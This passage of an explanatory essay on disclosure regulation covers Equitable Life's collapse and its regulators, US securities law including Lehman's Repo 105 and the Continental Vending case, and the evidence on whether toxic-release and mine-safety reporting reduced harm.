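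The letter is the clearest concealment in the case, but the reinsurance contract gave poor protection even without it. An official could have discovered this by asking what would happen if Equitable lost in court. At the end of 2000, Equitable was still deducting £808 million for the reinsurance. Without that deduction and the future profits, the £411 million left over becomes a shortfall of about £1.4 billion. After Equitable closed, the regulators assured the public that it had always been solvent for regulatory purposes. The Ombudsman found that this was untrue; Equitable had passed the solvency test only on the figures it filed.

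### What the regulators saw and let pass

The Ombudsman made ten findings of maladministration against the Department of Trade and Industry, the FSA and the Government Actuary's Department. Several concern facts that officials already had.

In its return for 1990, for example, Equitable valued its promises to policyholders using interest rates high enough that the government's actuaries should have questioned them. The government conceded in 2009 that they had not. The actuaries wrote to Equitable about the next three returns but never resolved the matter. They also doubted that Equitable could keep paying its bonuses, but did not raise this with the company.

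The government initially accepted these failures but denied that they had harmed anyone, arguing that Equitable's interest rates complied with the regulations. For 1992, Equitable needed a yield of 4.35% on its shares to justify its rates, but its shares yielded 4% on average. The government replied that Equitable could have matched its liabilities with its higher-yielding shares, leaving the rest with an average yield of 3.4%. It concluded that questions from the actuaries would not have changed the return.

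This may well be a correct reading of the regulations, but it is a poor defence of the return, because sorting the shares into two groups does not make the whole fund earn any more. The rule required only that some selection of assets could justify the rate, while a policyholder would want to know whether the fund could support both the guarantees and the bonuses. After a court judgment, the government accepted that the failures over these returns had also caused injustice.

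Experts also misread the returns. According to the Ombudsman, regulators knew that rating agencies were misjudging Equitable's strength because information was missing from the returns, and did nothing. Equitable kept an A+ rating until shortly before it closed. Some independent financial advisers had worried about its position as early as 1993. But Equitable sold through its own staff and paid brokers no commission, so they had little reason to study it. As a mutual, it also had no shareholders to do so.

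The regulators relied heavily on the appointed actuary, whom every life insurer was required to have. The actuary valued the insurer's promises each year and was supposed to alert the authorities if something was wrong. Roy Ranson became Equitable's appointed actuary in 1982 and was also its chief executive from 1991 to 1997, so during those years he was responsible for reporting problems with his own management. Penrose found that Ranson obstructed the regulators' scrutiny and failed to tell the board about the risks. The outside directors were in no position to challenge him, since none had relevant life insurance experience.

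The Ombudsman criticised the regulators for letting Ranson hold both posts. The government rejected this finding in its 2009 reply. It said officials had urged Equitable to separate the jobs but had no legal ground for insisting when Equitable refused, because Parliament had barred a company's officers from auditing its accounts but not from serving as its actuary. It added that policyholders knew about the arrangement and never objected. The Ombudsman thought the regulators had several powers they should at least have considered using, though she could not establish that the dual role had caused any injustice. Even on the government's account, the regulators knew this safeguard was compromised. They could have read Equitable's returns more sceptically without removing Ranson, although the government argued that Equitable might have challenged closer scrutiny in court.

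Before the Lords ruled on the Hyman case, the FSA asked Equitable to reflect in its returns what losing might cost, but did not follow up. The government accepted that this was maladministration but argued that it made no practical difference, because no rule required Equitable to disclose the figure and the regulator could not compel it to. Customers therefore kept buying policies without being able to learn from the returns how much the dispute that would close the company might cost.

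### Who was to blame

Penrose's central finding was that Equitable was "principally" to blame for its own misfortunes. He said its managers had chosen a bonus policy it could not afford, kept the board ignorant and used dubious valuation methods to support the reported figures. He thought the regulatory system had also failed policyholders, but he considered this a secondary factor. He attributed that failure more to the system not keeping up with the industry than to the way officials operated it.

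The Ombudsman blamed the officials, who she said had failed to use the wide powers Parliament had given them, including powers to protect what policyholders could reasonably expect. She called their conduct before July 1998 "passive, reactive, and complacent".

The Ombudsman and Penrose differed partly because they had different instructions. The Ombudsman had no authority to investigate Equitable itself, and she said she was not trying to explain what caused its difficulties. Penrose could examine everybody but did not judge whether anyone had breached a legal duty. The view that Equitable's managers caused the losses is consistent with the view that competent officials would have reduced them.

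They did disagree about the regime, and there is evidence for both views. Penrose based his case on how ministers had designed it. A 1973 Act let regulators protect policyholders' reasonable expectations, but ministers decided that officials should act on what they found in the returns. The returns did not have to include a liability for terminal bonuses, which made up much of what policyholders expected. An official who followed instructions could therefore read a return carefully and still miss the problem. According to Penrose, the department thought making insurers reserve for terminal bonuses would be "over cautious", and British negotiators led the resistance to stricter valuation in Europe.

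The reinsurance contract is the best evidence for the Ombudsman's case. The rules did not require the regulators to let Equitable count a contract that did not yet exist. She found that if they had refused, Equitable could not have declared a bonus in March 1999, and the public would have had a very clear warning of its condition. People who bought policies over the next twenty months would have known to be careful.

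Headdon called Penrose's report unbalanced and blamed the crisis on the Lords' ruling, according to *Former Equitable chief hits out at Penrose conclusions*, a report on the news site Politics.co.uk. The ruling did set off the crisis, and one court had agreed with Equitable. But Equitable's executives had discussed a cost of £1.5 billion two years earlier, and they continued to run the society without the money to meet it.

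### Forms that outlived the product

Booth, the historian of freedom with publicity, argues more broadly that the prescribed forms had barely changed since 1870 and discouraged better methods of valuation. The Treasury describes how successive regulations increased the information that insurers had to file, which is consistent with Equitable's 400 pages, but the extra information did not correct the main calculation.

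O'Brien (2009) explains that until 2004 the required valuation left out future bonuses. Insurers allowed for them indirectly by assuming a low rate of interest, which raised the liability for guaranteed benefits. This gave some protection, but readers could not tell how much bonus the extra liability would cover. Equitable introduced its terminal bonus only in 1973. As terminal bonuses became more important across the industry, a valuation that left them out became a worse guide to what an insurer would have to pay.

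A fixed form makes companies comparable, but it can also penalise a company that reports more than the form requires. If the invented office included its 20 of terminal bonus among its liabilities, it would report a shortfall of 12, while an identical rival that followed the form would report 8 to spare. Customers comparing the two would choose the rival. An office therefore has little reason to improve its reporting alone, so whoever controls the form has to make the change. In 1988 officials proposed updating life insurance regulation, but Penrose found that the minister did not regard it as a high priority.

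Company law also required Equitable to publish an annual report and accounts, which valued its liabilities differently from its regulatory returns. A second valuation helps readers only if they can reconcile it with the first. The Commons Treasury Committee concluded in 2001 that policyholders could not easily establish Equitable's true position.

### Realistic reporting, and compensation

By 2005 the FSA had introduced "realistic reporting" for with-profits insurers, which required them to reserve for terminal bonuses. The invented office would now have to show liabilities of 112 against assets of 100. The FSA also began to phase out the counting of future profits. These changes addressed practices the old rules had permitted, but they would not have exposed the side letter, because a realistic valuation is still wrong if the insurer hides the terms of its contracts.

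The FSA also moved key decisions about investments and profit distribution from the appointed actuary to the company's board. This ended the reliance on one person's judgement, but the power alone would have done little to help a board like Equitable's, which had not understood its actuary's reports. The government therefore commissioned reviews of how mutual insurers were governed and of the actuarial profession.

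Equitable's policyholders received their guaranteed benefits, and the company was never formally insolvent. In January 2002 they voted for a compromise in which customers with annuity guarantees gave up those guarantees for a 17.5% increase in their policy values. Those without guarantees gave up their legal claims for a 2.5% increase. Equitable's new board sued the company's auditors, Ernst & Young, initially for £2 billion, and its former directors for £3.3 billion. The board dropped both cases, which had cost Equitable about £40 million.

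That left the state as the remaining source of compensation. The Ombudsman had recommended compensating people who would have done better with another insurer. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Injustice unremedied* recounts that a parliamentary committee endorsed her proposal. In January 2009, however, the government offered payments only to those who had suffered "disproportionate impact". A more generous scheme followed in 2010. HM Treasury's *Equitable Life Payment Scheme* (2016) states that the government had accepted all her findings of maladministration, which meant it had dropped its earlier objection to the finding about Ranson's two jobs.

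The scheme promised to cover the full relative losses of people already drawing with-profits annuities, the amount by which they were worse off than they would have been elsewhere. Parliament limited the total for everyone else to £775 million, or 22.4% of their relative losses. The National Audit Office's *Administering the Equitable Life Payment Scheme* (2013) gives a total provision of £1.5 billion. By 31 August 2016 the scheme had paid more than £1.12 billion to 932,805 policyholders, according to a memorandum published by UK Parliament. The National Audit Office's *Equitable Life payment scheme* (2021) records that 894,507 of these people were not annuitants and shared £751 million, an average of about £840 each. The scheme has since closed to new claims and recalculation requests. The Treasury has said that reopening it would take 12 to 18 months and cost taxpayers a significant sum,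 and that it has seen no evidence that this would lead to further payments.

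## United States securities law: disclosure instead of approval, and the duty not to mislead

American states supervised their insurers closely, but in 1933 Congress chose disclosure for companies that sell shares and bonds to the public. It could instead have required prior approval, as a Kansas law of 1911 did. A company needed a permit from the Kansas bank commissioner before it could sell securities in the state, and he could refuse if he thought its plans were unfair to investors or unlikely to earn them a fair return. Most other states passed their own versions. People called them "blue sky" laws, after promoters who would supposedly sell building lots in the sky. "Merit review" is the legal term for an official's judgement of whether an offering is sound enough to sell.

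Merit review can protect people who would never read a prospectus, but it requires an official to predict how a business will do. In December 1980 Massachusetts kept Apple from selling its first public shares to the state's small investors because regulators there thought the shares were too risky.

The best-known argument for disclosure came from Louis Brandeis, a Boston lawyer who later sat on the Supreme Court. "Sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants," he wrote in *Other People's Money* (1914), where he attacked the large commissions that investment banks took for selling securities. He wanted banks to state their commission in every prospectus and advertisement, so that buyers could see how much of their money the bank was keeping and refuse to pay it. He did not want the law to fix those commissions or save investors from bad bargains.

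Brandeis insisted that the facts had to reach the investor. He thought filing them only with an official would be almost as useless as a food law that let a manufacturer send its ingredient list to a government department and leave it off the label. Britain's Act of 1870 would not have met this standard, because policyholders had to ask for an insurer's accounts.

The Securities Act of 1933 followed Brandeis in relying on disclosure. A company selling securities to the public had to register them by filing a detailed statement and give buyers a prospectus. Federal officials could stop a sale if the statement was incomplete or misleading, but not because the business was bad. A company could sell shares in a hopeless gold mine if it described the mine honestly. The states kept their own laws, and merit review continued alongside the federal system until 1996, when Congress exempted shares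 listed on the main exchanges from state review.

The Act made no provision for updating the statement after the sale, although most investors buy securities that somebody else already owns (SEC Historical Society, 1975). The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 therefore required listed companies to keep reporting. It also created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to administer both Acts. The main reports today are the annual Form 10-K and the quarterly Form 10-Q.

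### Audits, lawsuits and prosecutions

In 1870 the House of Commons discussed giving insurers an independent auditor and dropped the idea. The 1933 Act required an independent accountant to certify a company's financial statements, although the company chose and paid him.

The Act also made it easier to sue. If a registration statement contains an important falsehood or omission, buyers can claim their losses from the company, its directors, the banks that sold the securities and the accountants who certified the figures, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has almost no defence, but the others can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. This gives the banks and accountants a reason to question the company's figures before the public sees them. The 1934 Act made it a crime to knowingly and wilfully put a misleading statement in a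 required report.

### Did investors gain?

The Chicago economist George Stigler doubted that any of this helped. In *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964), he compared how buyers of new shares had done before and after the SEC was created. According to ProMarket, a website about economics and regulation, he studied every new industrial stock worth more than $2.5 million issued from 1923 to 1928 and every one worth more than $5 million issued from 1949 to 1955. He compared each stock's price over five years with the market as a whole.

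In both periods, buyers lost about a fifth of their money relative to the market in the first year. Stocks from the later period held up better after that, but by the fifth year Stigler did not find the difference statistically significant. He concluded that registration "had no important effect on the quality of new securities sold to the public". Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied in the same journal that his figures supported the SEC more than he admitted. Individual stocks' results also varied much less in the later period, which matters to someone who owns only a few.

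Average returns are a poor test of disclosure. In the earlier example of three firms, buyers who cannot tell them apart pay each £60 and lose nothing on average, even though the worst firm collects twice what its product is worth. If investors in the 1920s allowed for how little they knew when they priced shares, disclosure could have sent money to better companies without raising the average return. Stigler also measured only what the federal rules added, because state laws and stock exchanges already required some disclosure in the 1920s.

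George Benston made a closer comparison in 1973. About 62% of the New York Stock Exchange companies he studied had published their sales before the 1934 Act required it. If the Act had given investors valuable information, the shares of the other 38% should have behaved differently once they had to publish. Benston found no important difference. But nearly all these companies already published their profits and a balance sheet, so he was testing only the value of adding sales figures for some of the country's best-known businesses.

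Better evidence came from 1964, when Congress extended the reporting duties to the larger companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers instead of on an exchange. Most over-the-counter companies had not been covered before. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compared the newly covered companies with similar listed companies, for which little had changed. The shares of the companies most affected rose by about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. Between the first proposal of the law and its taking effect, the extra gain was between 11.5% and 22.1%.

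The 3.5% figure is more reliable, because fewer other events could have affected prices in a few weeks than in the much longer period. Neither figure shows that the companies became more productive by that amount. Some of the gain may have come from preventing insiders from enriching themselves at other shareholders' expense, but Greenstone and colleagues could not tell how much.

The law professor Howell Jackson (2024) describes Stigler's article as a turning point in academic opinion of the SEC. In it, Stigler mainly criticized a long study of the securities markets that the SEC had just completed, which he said made poor use of evidence and theory. That study had recommended extending disclosure requirements to over-the-counter companies. Congress adopted that recommendation four months after Stigler's article appeared, which made possible a better test than his.

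All three tests measure returns to shareholders, so a company would count as a success even if it made its profits by harming outsiders who could not force it to compensate them.

### How Lehman shrank at the end of each quarter

Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, was subject to all of these rules when it went bankrupt in September 2008. The bankruptcy court appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to investigate the collapse. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) devotes a volume to a transaction that Lehman's staff called Repo 105.

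An ordinary repo, or repurchase agreement, is a short-term loan. A bank hands over bonds, receives cash, and agrees to buy the bonds back a few days later for the same sum plus interest. Because the bank will get the bonds back, it keeps them on its balance sheet. It also records the cash as an asset and the duty to repay as a debt.

In a Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash and promised to buy the bonds back, usually within seven to ten days. (A version using shares required $108.) Despite the promise, Lehman recorded the transaction as a sale, removed the bonds from its balance sheet and recorded no debt. It then used the cash to repay other debts. A few days into the next quarter, it borrowed again, bought the bonds back and returned them to its balance sheet.

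Valukas illustrates the effect with a simplified version of Lehman's balance sheet. In each case below, the bank raises $50 billion and uses it to repay other debts. Net leverage is assets, excluding certain low-risk items, divided by the owners' capital.

| $ billion | Before | After an ordinary repo | After a Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds and other securities | 350 | 350 | 300 |
| Total assets | 800 | 800 | 750 |
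| Recorded debts | 773 | 773 | 723 |
| Debts left out | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Owners' capital | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Net leverage | 16.7 | 16.7 | 14.8 |

The bank owes $773 billion in every column. The Repo 105 only makes it look smaller and safer, and only while the transaction lasts.

Lehman had used Repo 105 since 2001, but needed it more after mid-2007, when investors and rating agencies began pressing investment banks to reduce their leverage. Lehman could have reduced its leverage honestly by selling property loans, but it could sell many of them only at a heavy loss, and the low prices would have cast doubt on the values it claimed for the rest. Few lenders wanted such assets in Repo 105 transactions, so Lehman mostly used government bonds and other easily traded securities.

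| End of quarter | Moved through Repo 105 | Reported net leverage | Without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

At its reported net leverage of 12.1, Lehman would have lost all its capital if its net assets had fallen in value by about 8.3%. Without Repo 105, its leverage would have been 13.9, and a fall of 7.2% would have been enough. Repo 105 made Lehman look safer at every reporting date, although leverage fell by about four points over these months with or without it. Repo 105 lowered reported net leverage by at least 1.7, and papers from Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, record that the bank treated a change of 0.1 as important enough to reopen its books.

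Lehman's staff knew the purpose of the Repo 105 transactions. These cost more than ordinary repos, which Lehman could have arranged using the same bonds and much the same lenders. As the quarter ended in May, one trader reported that "anything that moves is getting 105'd". The bank's financial controller, Martin Kelly, told Valukas that the transactions had no substance and that he had warned two successive finance chiefs about the risk to Lehman's reputation.

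### A defensible sale and a false picture

The argument for recording a sale depended on an American accounting standard, SFAS 140. Under it, a bank that had promised to buy back its bonds could record a sale only if it had given up control of them. One test was whether the bank held enough cash to replace the bonds if the lender failed to return them. A bank that had received $98 for $100 of bonds could replace nearly all of them, so it still had control. The standard gave 98% as an example of enough cash and said that other arrangements would typically fall well outside its guideline.

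Lehman received $100 for $105 of bonds, or about 95% of their value. It argued that this was too little to buy replacements and that it had therefore given up control of the bonds. The lenders had generally not asked for the extra $5 of bonds. Lehman offered it to get the accounting result, and recorded its right to buy back $105 of bonds for $100 as a $5 asset.

The standard also required the bonds to be beyond the reach of Lehman's creditors if it went bankrupt, which in practice meant Lehman needed a lawyer to certify a true sale. It could not find an American law firm willing to give that opinion. The London firm Linklaters gave it under English law, so Lehman's American businesses sent their bonds to its London subsidiary, which carried out the transactions. Valukas did not decide whether the transactions complied with SFAS 140, because he thought Lehman's reports could be misleading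 either way.

Even a reader who knew the accounting standard thoroughly could not have corrected Lehman's figures, because Lehman disclosed neither the size of its Repo 105 transactions nor its reason for calling them sales. A Victorian actuary, by contrast, could recalculate an insurer's liabilities because the insurer had to state the interest rate it used. The notes to Lehman's accounts said that it treated repurchase agreements as loans. The transactions did not show up in its cash balance, because it had already spent the money on repaying debts. When analysts asked how Lehman was reducing its leverage, its finance chief, Erin Callan, spoke of selling assets and did not mention Repo 105. The rating agencies, the regulators and Lehman's directors did not know about it either.

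### The duty to add what the form leaves out

American securities law has a general rule against this kind of nominal compliance. The SEC's Rule 408 applies it to registration statements, and Rule 12b-20 applies it to later reports. A company must disclose everything the form asks for, plus any other material fact needed to keep the required statements from misleading readers. A fact is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the overall picture.

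The duty not to mislead makes it harder for a company to defend a misleading disclosure by pointing to its compliance with accounting rules. SFAS 140 may have allowed Lehman to leave $50 billion of debt off its balance sheet. But Lehman also published its net leverage and told readers how it treated repos, and both statements misled anybody who did not know about Repo 105. Lehman could have kept its accounting and disclosed the amount and purpose of the transactions and the date the bonds would return, although this would have made the transactions pointless.

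The duty not to mislead depends on what the company has already said. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot use the SEC's main anti-fraud rule to sue over pure silence, even where a regulation required the company to speak. They need a statement that the silence made misleading. The 1933 Act is stricter about registration statements and lets investors sue when one leaves out a required fact. Lehman's investors had statements to point to, but a company that said less about its leverage would have been harder to sue.

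### Continental Vending

The leading case on whether accounting standards excuse a misleading statement concerned a much smaller company, the Continental Vending Machine Corporation. Its president, Harold Roth, also ran an affiliated lender called Valley. Continental lent money to Valley, and Valley lent it to Roth, who used it to speculate in stocks. By the end of September 1962, Valley owed Continental $3.5 million and could not repay it, because Roth could not repay Valley.

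Continental's auditors learned this before they certified its accounts in February 1963. They agreed to count the debt as an asset if Roth put up enough collateral. A footnote to the accounts then described Valley's debt, less what Continental owed Valley, as "secured" by "marketable securities" worth more than the amount due.

The footnote did not mention that Roth had taken the money, that the debt had grown to $3.9 million, or that about 80% of the securities were Continental's own shares and bonds, which would become worthless if Continental failed. It also subtracted what Continental owed Valley, which was wrong because Valley had pledged those debts to its banks. The auditors valued the securities at $2,978,000, less than the $3.9 million owed. Ten days later, after the share price collapsed, the securities were worth $395,000.

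The government prosecuted three of the auditors. Eight eminent accountants testified in their defense that, apart from the mistaken subtraction, the footnote was consistent with accepted accounting principles. The defendants asked the judge to tell the jury that it could convict them only if they had wilfully disregarded those principles. He refused and told the jury that compliance could be very persuasive evidence of honesty but was not necessarily conclusive. The jury convicted all three.

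In the appeal court's opinion upholding the convictions, *United States of America, Appellee, v. Carl J. Simon*, Judge Henry Friendly (1969) reasoned that accounting principles assume an ordinary audit, in which nothing has led the accountant to suspect the company's managers of dishonesty. But these auditors knew that their client's president was looting the company. If a certificate did not at least imply that the auditors knew of no such looting, Friendly wrote, the public's reliance on it would be "a snare and a delusion". The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (1969), the profession's national body, urged the Supreme Court to hear a further appeal, but the Court declined.

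### Limits of the duty, and what happened after Lehman

Friendly said the jury did not have to accept the accountants' view, at least when they could point to no specific rule and were relying on a general judgement of what was fair. That qualification matters for Lehman, which could point to a specific rule with a percentage in it. Later courts went further, and Valukas cites a 2006 decision by the same appeal court that accounts can follow particular accounting rules and still be misleading. But a specific rule still helps a defendant, because it is evidence that he believed he was acting properly.

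Criminal cases require proof of what somebody knew and intended. The prosecutors in *Simon* had to show that the three auditors knew the footnote was misleading and meant to deceive. They could not show the jury an ordinary motive, since none of the auditors stood to profit from the false accounts. The convictions brought only fines of $7,000 and $5,000, and no prison sentences.

The duty also relies on people inside the system to recognise a misleading figure and object to it. In June 2008 a Lehman executive, Matthew Lee, told Ernst & Young that the bank had moved $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of the quarter. One auditor wrote this down, but the firm did not mention it to the board's audit committee when they spoke the next day, although the committee's chairman had asked to hear every allegation Lee made. Less than four weeks later Ernst & Young signed its review of the quarter's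 accounts. The partner in charge, William Schlich, told Valukas that he did not remember Lee raising the subject, but did not dispute his colleague's notes.

Valukas concluded that there was enough evidence to support claims against Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, three former finance chiefs and Ernst & Young, but he did not find any of them liable. Prosecutors charged nobody over Repo 105, and the SEC brought no case. In 2011 a federal judge let investors pursue their claim about Repo 105, but the defendants settled before a trial, so no jury decided whether Lehman's reports had misled investors. Ernst & Young paid investors $99 million in 2013. Other defendants, including banks, directors and officers, paid more than $500 million, and insurers covered the directors' and officers' $90 million share.

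The body that writes American accounting standards acted on the loophole in April 2011, two and a half years after the bankruptcy. It removed the test of whether a bank held enough cash to replace its bonds, so a bank could no longer report a loan as a sale by handing over an extra $5 of bonds.

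## Chemical plants, mines and gas wells: whether reporting reduced harm

Investors who lost money on Lehman had chosen to buy its shares or bonds. Someone who lives beside a chemical plant may never have dealt with the company that owns it, and a miner who quits may only find work in another mine. Both usually depend on other people to act on what the company discloses.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

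In December 1984 poisonous gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. Most of the Act concerned planning for accidents, but Section 313 created a public database of toxic chemicals. An official guide, *The Toxics Release Inventory and Factors to Consider When Using TRI Data*, explains that the database names each plant and shows how much of each listed chemical it released during the year, in accidents and in routine operation.

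The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the inventory. Factories, power stations and mines send in their figures by 1 July each year, and the EPA received reports from 21,669 facilities for 2023. Facilities that handle only small amounts of a chemical are exempt. Sphera, a company that sells reporting software, gives the usual thresholds as 25,000 pounds a year for a chemical that a plant makes or processes and 10,000 pounds for one it uses in other ways, such as cleaning.

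Section 313 sets no limit on releases. Other laws cap some pollutants, but under this one a plant may release a million pounds of a listed chemical as long as it reports the amount. The published total also adds up pounds of different chemicals regardless of their toxicity, so a plant that replaces 10,000 pounds of a mild irritant with 1,000 pounds of a potent carcinogen will show a 90% reduction.

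Plants often estimate these releases instead of measuring them. According to the EPA (2025), plants should use measurements they already have, such as those from chimney monitoring required by another law. If they have none, or the readings are unrepresentative, they must make "reasonable estimates". The Oregon Department of Environmental Quality warns in *EPA Toxics Release Inventory Information* that the figures are the facilities' own estimates. The law requires plants to publish figures but not to measure their releases, which limits how much managers can learn from reporting.

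A plant can estimate a release by multiplying its production by an emission factor, a standard figure for how much of the chemical usually escapes per unit of production. It can also use a mass balance, which subtracts the amount it can account for from the amount it bought. If a factory buys 1,000,000 pounds of solvent and finds 980,000 pounds in its products and waste drums, it reports that the other 20,000 pounds evaporated. But a 1% error in the 980,000 would be 9,800 pounds, so the true release could be anywhere from about 10,000 to 30,000 pounds.

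### Why a falling total proves little

Reported releases fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999. The EPA (2025) reports a 54% fall between 1998 and 2023, while the American economy grew by about three-quarters. The two figures cannot be combined into one trend because the inventory covered more industries from 1998. In 2000 the EPA described a broad consensus that publication, followed by the work of citizens' groups and journalists, had led industry to act.

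The main difficulty with this claim is that nobody kept a national record of toxic releases before the inventory began. If releases were already falling by 4% a year, they would have dropped by 36% over the eleven years to 1999 even without disclosure. Partly for this reason, *Internalizing Externalities* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2025) describes the evidence on the inventory as mixed and changes in releases as hard to attribute to the disclosure rule.

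Releases also change for reasons unrelated to publicity. EPA's *Trends in Releases* lists production rates, raw materials and pollution controls among them. Releases fell by 21% between 2013 and 2022, and metal mines contributed the most to the fall by putting less waste on land. A mine's waste depends heavily on how much rock it digs and what the rock contains, so a mine may report less because it dug less that year.

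At oil refineries, the effect of disclosure is hard to separate from that of other rules. Refineries already had to limit ordinary air pollutants, and the equipment they install for this can also capture toxic ones. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* linked refineries' reported releases to Census data on the same plants to test the common belief that disclosure had reduced toxic releases. Bonetti and colleagues cite her study among those that have left the inventory's effect "heavily debated".

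### Investors, newspapers and house buyers

There is better evidence that people noticed the figures. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) studied the EPA's release of the first data in June 1989. Journalists were more likely to write about companies that had reported more pollution, and the average reporting company lost $4.1 million in stock-market value that day. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares had fallen most later reduced their reported emissions by more than other companies in their industries.

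This fits the idea that investors pushed companies to clean up. Shareholders had a financial reason to react, since heavy pollution can lead to lawsuits, clean-up costs and stricter laws. But the companies whose figures shocked investors were probably also those with the most waste left to cut cheaply, and some may have had an unusually bad first year. Either would have made their emissions fall faster than their rivals' even if share prices had not moved. The companies also reported their own emissions, so a company under pressure could show a reduction just by lowering its estimates.

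The same problem affects research on the press. In *Press and Leaks*, Campa (2012) examined 25,523 plants from 1998 to 2009 and found that those with more newspapers nearby received more coverage of their toxic emissions and reported lower emissions. A local newspaper may well make a plant manager more careful about emissions, but it may also lead him to choose emission factors that produce lower estimates.

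After the inventory expanded in 1998, news coverage of the new data also lowered house prices, but only within about half a mile of the largest polluters. Homeowners bore this loss, and it cost the plants nothing directly.

### Reductions that happen only on paper

A plant can report a lower figure without releasing any less, which critics call a paper reduction. Suppose a plant uses 1,000,000 pounds of a solvent and assumes that 2% escapes, so it reports a release of 20,000 pounds. The next year it operates exactly as before but adopts a newer emission factor of 1.2%, so it reports 12,000 pounds, a 40% drop.

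The new factor may be better, which would make the second report more accurate than the first, but the fall between them is still false. A reader would need to recalculate both years with the same factor to correct it.

The reporting threshold can have a bigger effect. A plant that uses 10,500 pounds of a cleaning fluid and lets 8,000 pounds evaporate has to report. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds the next year, it falls below the threshold and no longer has to report the chemical. The inventory then shows 8,000 pounds less in releases, though the real reduction was probably a few hundred.

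Reported totals also depend on which plants have to report. The EPA (2025) attributes a fall in air releases mainly to electricity companies, which released less hydrochloric and sulphuric acid. But a power station that burns only natural gas does not have to report. When a company replaces a coal-fired station with a gas-fired one, much of the fall in acid is real, because gas produces far less of it, but the inventory omits any toxic chemicals the new station releases.

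Changes to the reporting rules can also raise reported releases when actual releases have not risen. For 2023 the EPA (2025) added nine PFAS, long-lasting industrial chemicals found in products such as non-stick coatings, and 12 other chemicals to the list that plants must report. A plant that had released one of these for years would then have more to report. A fair comparison between years therefore has to use the same chemicals and industries.

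### Checking the reports against the air

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the plants' emissions reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors. Large reported drops in emissions did not always come with similar drops in the amount of the chemical in the air.

This is reason to distrust the reports, but it doesn't show that any particular plant lied. A monitor also picks up chemicals from traffic and businesses too small to report, and the wind may carry a plant's emissions away from the monitor. If a plant produced a fifth of the chemical at a monitor and halved its emissions, the reading would fall by only a tenth.

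Marchi and Hamilton's other test examined the first digits of the reported figures, so it needed no monitor near the plant. Many collections of figures that range from very small to very large follow Benford's law, under which about 30% of the figures begin with 1, about 18% with 2 and fewer than 5% with 9. A quantity that grows by a steady percentage has to double to get from 100 to 200, but has to grow by only a ninth to get from 900 to 1,000, so it begins with 1 for much longer than it begins with 9. People who invent figures are likely to spread the first digits more evenly or use round numbers such as 500.

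Where the monitors' readings followed such a pattern, Marchi and Hamilton expected the plants' reports to follow it too, but the reports for lead and nitric acid did not. However, an honest estimate can also be a round number, so a bad fit may show only that managers were guessing. A good fit does not prove that the reports are right either, because if every plant used an emission factor half as large as it should be, all the figures would halve and still fit the pattern.

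Later research gives some reason to trust the reports. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) applied the digit test to lead reports from before and after a change in regulation, and found that they had become more accurate. *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health* (Currie and Schmieder, 2008) compared reported releases with birth and death records. Higher reported releases were associated with shorter pregnancies and lower birth weights, and for several chemicals with more infant deaths. These associations would be unlikely if the reports were mostly false.

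The inventory therefore shows where large releases occur, but it is a poor measure of whether reporting reduced harm. A better test needs a comparison group and a measure of harm that the company cannot easily adjust.

### Mine records that were already public

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Senator Jay Rockefeller responded by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. The section requires companies that report to the SEC to list their mines' serious safety violations, proposed fines and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. If an inspector issues an "imminent danger order", the company generally has to tell investors within four business days. Companies must report these facts even when they are not material to investors.

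When Rockefeller complained that companies did not have to disclose their safety records, the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration had been publishing every mine's inspections, violations and injuries on its website since 2000. His rule put this information where investors were more likely to see it.

Finding them on the website took some work, because it listed mines one at a time, often under the name of a subsidiary. An investor worried about safety at Berkshire Hathaway, for example, would have had to know that it owned MidAmerican Energy, which owned most of a power company that owned several mines.

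Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines whose owners had to follow this rule with mines whose owners, usually private companies, were exempt. If, for example, injuries fell by 5% at the exempt mines and by 18% at the others, they would attribute the 13-point difference to the rule. This method assumes that both groups would have had the same trend in injuries without the rule, as they did in the years before 2010. They published a later version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), in an accounting journal.

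The 2016 version covers 2002 to 2013. After the rule, inspectors issued about 11% fewer citations per hour of inspection at the affected mines, relative to the others. Injuries per hour worked fell by about 13%. The researchers counted only deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries that kept a miner off work for at least a week. Affected mines averaged 1.45 such injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers, so a 13% reduction means about one fewer injury a year for every 500 miners.

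The injury figures are stronger evidence than the citation figures, because an inspector who knows that a serious citation will appear in a company's annual report might be persuaded to record it as minor. However, Christensen and colleagues found that minor citations fell too, whereas such downgrading would have increased them. A serious injury is much harder to conceal than a violation, and a mine that fails to report one risks criminal penalties.

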